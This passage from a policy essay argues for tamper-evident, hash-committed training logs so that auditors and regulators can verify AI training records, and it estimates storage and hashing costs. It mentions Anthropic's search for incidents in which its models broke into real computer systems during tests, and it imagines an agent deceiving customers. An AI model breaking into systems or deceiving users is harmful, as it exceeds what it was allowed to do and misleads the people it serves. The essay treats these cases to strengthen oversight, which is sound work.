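Even an honest company can mistakenly believe it has found all the relevant records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it discovered a set that the first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning environments. A first filter flagged 9.2 million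 of them, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. This search found no other incidents as serious.

If Anthropic had numbered every session and committed to the list, METR could have checked that the search covered every logged session.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting on evidence about AI systems, notes that outside evaluators often have few resources and can see little of how developers build their models. It suggests that better tools could let developers give evaluators more access to sensitive information.

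### Proposals for verified training

Proposals for checking training go much further than these laws, but none has legal force. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a prototype "Secure AI Bill of Materials" built by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, and the company Mithril Security. This record uses security hardware to show where a model came from and that nobody has altered it. It is a proof of concept, not a standard, and it resembles Atlas, the system of signed training steps, which also depends on trustworthy hardware.

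Developers can already use internet standards to build an append-only log, write each entry in a canonical format or disclose chosen fields. These standards do not define what an entry about a rollout should contain, including whether it must identify the version of the environment. Without an agreed set of fields, each developer could choose its own, and auditors would have trouble comparing the logs. The Illinois bill requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which offer little guidance on reinforcement learning logs.

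Other proposals concern agreements between countries. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by researchers at RAND and other organisations, gives the example of states that agree to release powerful models widely only after evaluating their risks. It proposes six layers of verification so that the system does not depend on any single layer. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, argues that governments should be able to prove claims about AI development instead of relying on documents. One such claim is that a group of computers is only running finished models, not training new ones.

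The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the origin of training data among the things that inspectors could verify now or soon, along with the amount and location of computing power. The case for computing power is strong, because computing power is measurable and only a few companies have much of it. The claim about training data is optimistic, because nobody has verified the origin of all the experience used to train a frontier model. The field is also small. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop where about 40 people planned how to prepare for future agreements.

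A national regulator can accept weaker technical evidence than an international inspector can, because it can also fine a company, question its employees under oath and protect whistleblowers. A record that only makes lying risky may therefore be enough for a regulator. A government that suspects a rival state cannot count on any of these powers, so it needs evidence that would be reliable even if the other side controlled all the witnesses.

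### Whether to require dated commitments now

Even before complete proofs of training are available, regulators could require the largest developers to hash their training experience after every round, give the hashes to an outside party and keep the underlying records for a set time. Developers would not have to prove anything more until an auditor asked.

The main argument for starting early is that nobody can backdate a commitment. Suppose a developer trains a model in spring 2027 and has its first Illinois audit in spring 2028. Unless it makes outside commitments during training, it has a year to alter its logs undetected. A commitment made after each round lets the auditor, or an investigator years later, detect any later change to that round's logs. If an agent started deceiving customers in 2029, investigators could search rollouts that the developer had committed to before anyone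 knew what to look for.

Early commitments would also make it possible to use some methods that do not exist yet. A developer that had committed to its rollouts could later use a zero-knowledge proof to prove a claim about their contents. Proving the whole training computation would also need commitments from inside each training step, but requiring those now would be premature.

The hashes themselves would require little storage or computation, although cost is a reasonable concern. If the developer published four hashes for each of the delivery-robot run's 1,000 rounds, they would take up 128 KB. Hashing all 12,600 TB of uncompressed video would take about 3,500 processor-core hours at 1 GB per second per core, compared with 63,000 GPU-hours to generate the video.

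Storage is the expensive part. Keeping the video for five years would cost about $756,000 at $1 per terabyte per month, roughly the price of the cheapest archive storage. If a GPU costs $2 an hour, that is six times what the video cost to generate. A rule could avoid most of this expense by having the auditor pick three rollouts at random as soon as the developer has committed to each round. Keeping only the video of those 3,000 rollouts would take 3.8 TB and cost about $230 over five years. But investigators in 2029 could then search only the sample, and nobody could re-run the training updates. Language-model rollouts are mostly text and take up far less space, so a regulator could reasonably require the full record for them.

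Developers will also worry about trade secrets, because the number and timing of even salted hashes can show how quickly a policy is learning. To keep this from competitors, a developer could send the hashes to its auditor and a regulator in confidence. The engrossed Illinois bill exempts auditors' working papers from the state's freedom of information law when they are held by the two agencies that receive audit reports. If the hashes were confidential, the public would have to trust the auditor and regulator. Publishing a single hash each week that covers everything deposited so far would prevent them from secretly helping the developer replace an old hash.

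A complete record also creates legal risks for the developer. Copyright holders could demand it in court, and a developer that had deleted its data would have less to hand over. These risks are real, but they are a poor reason for a regulator to let developers delete the evidence.

Commitments could also give false assurance. A company could advertise its training data as "cryptographically verified" when the hashes can show only that the data has not changed since the company committed to it. A rule should therefore specify what a developer may claim, such as "unaltered since 3 March 2027", and treat broader claims as misleading.

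Rules for training logs should also allow for accidents like those that have broken certificate logs run by honest operators. The rules could require a developer to report a break within a few days, keep the damaged log and start a new one. The auditor could then re-run some of the training from either side of the break. Frequent breaks, or breaks just before an audit, would justify a closer look.

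The most persuasive objection is that auditors learn more from direct access than from tamper-evident records. Jurkovic and colleagues changed their view of Anthropic's monitoring because they read examples, and they could not have learned what those examples contained from a hash. Evaluators with access like an employee's can also ask staff about unexpected findings. If a regulator could require only one of the two, it should choose access.

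But access alone does not show whether the files have changed since training. An evaluator who arrives in 2028 sees them as they are in 2028, and the developer would have had time to alter or delete anything it wanted to hide. If an outside party already held the committed hashes, the evaluator could check that the files were the ones the developer had recorded during training and that no numbered rollout was missing. This would reveal very little extra information, because the evaluator would be reading the files anyway.
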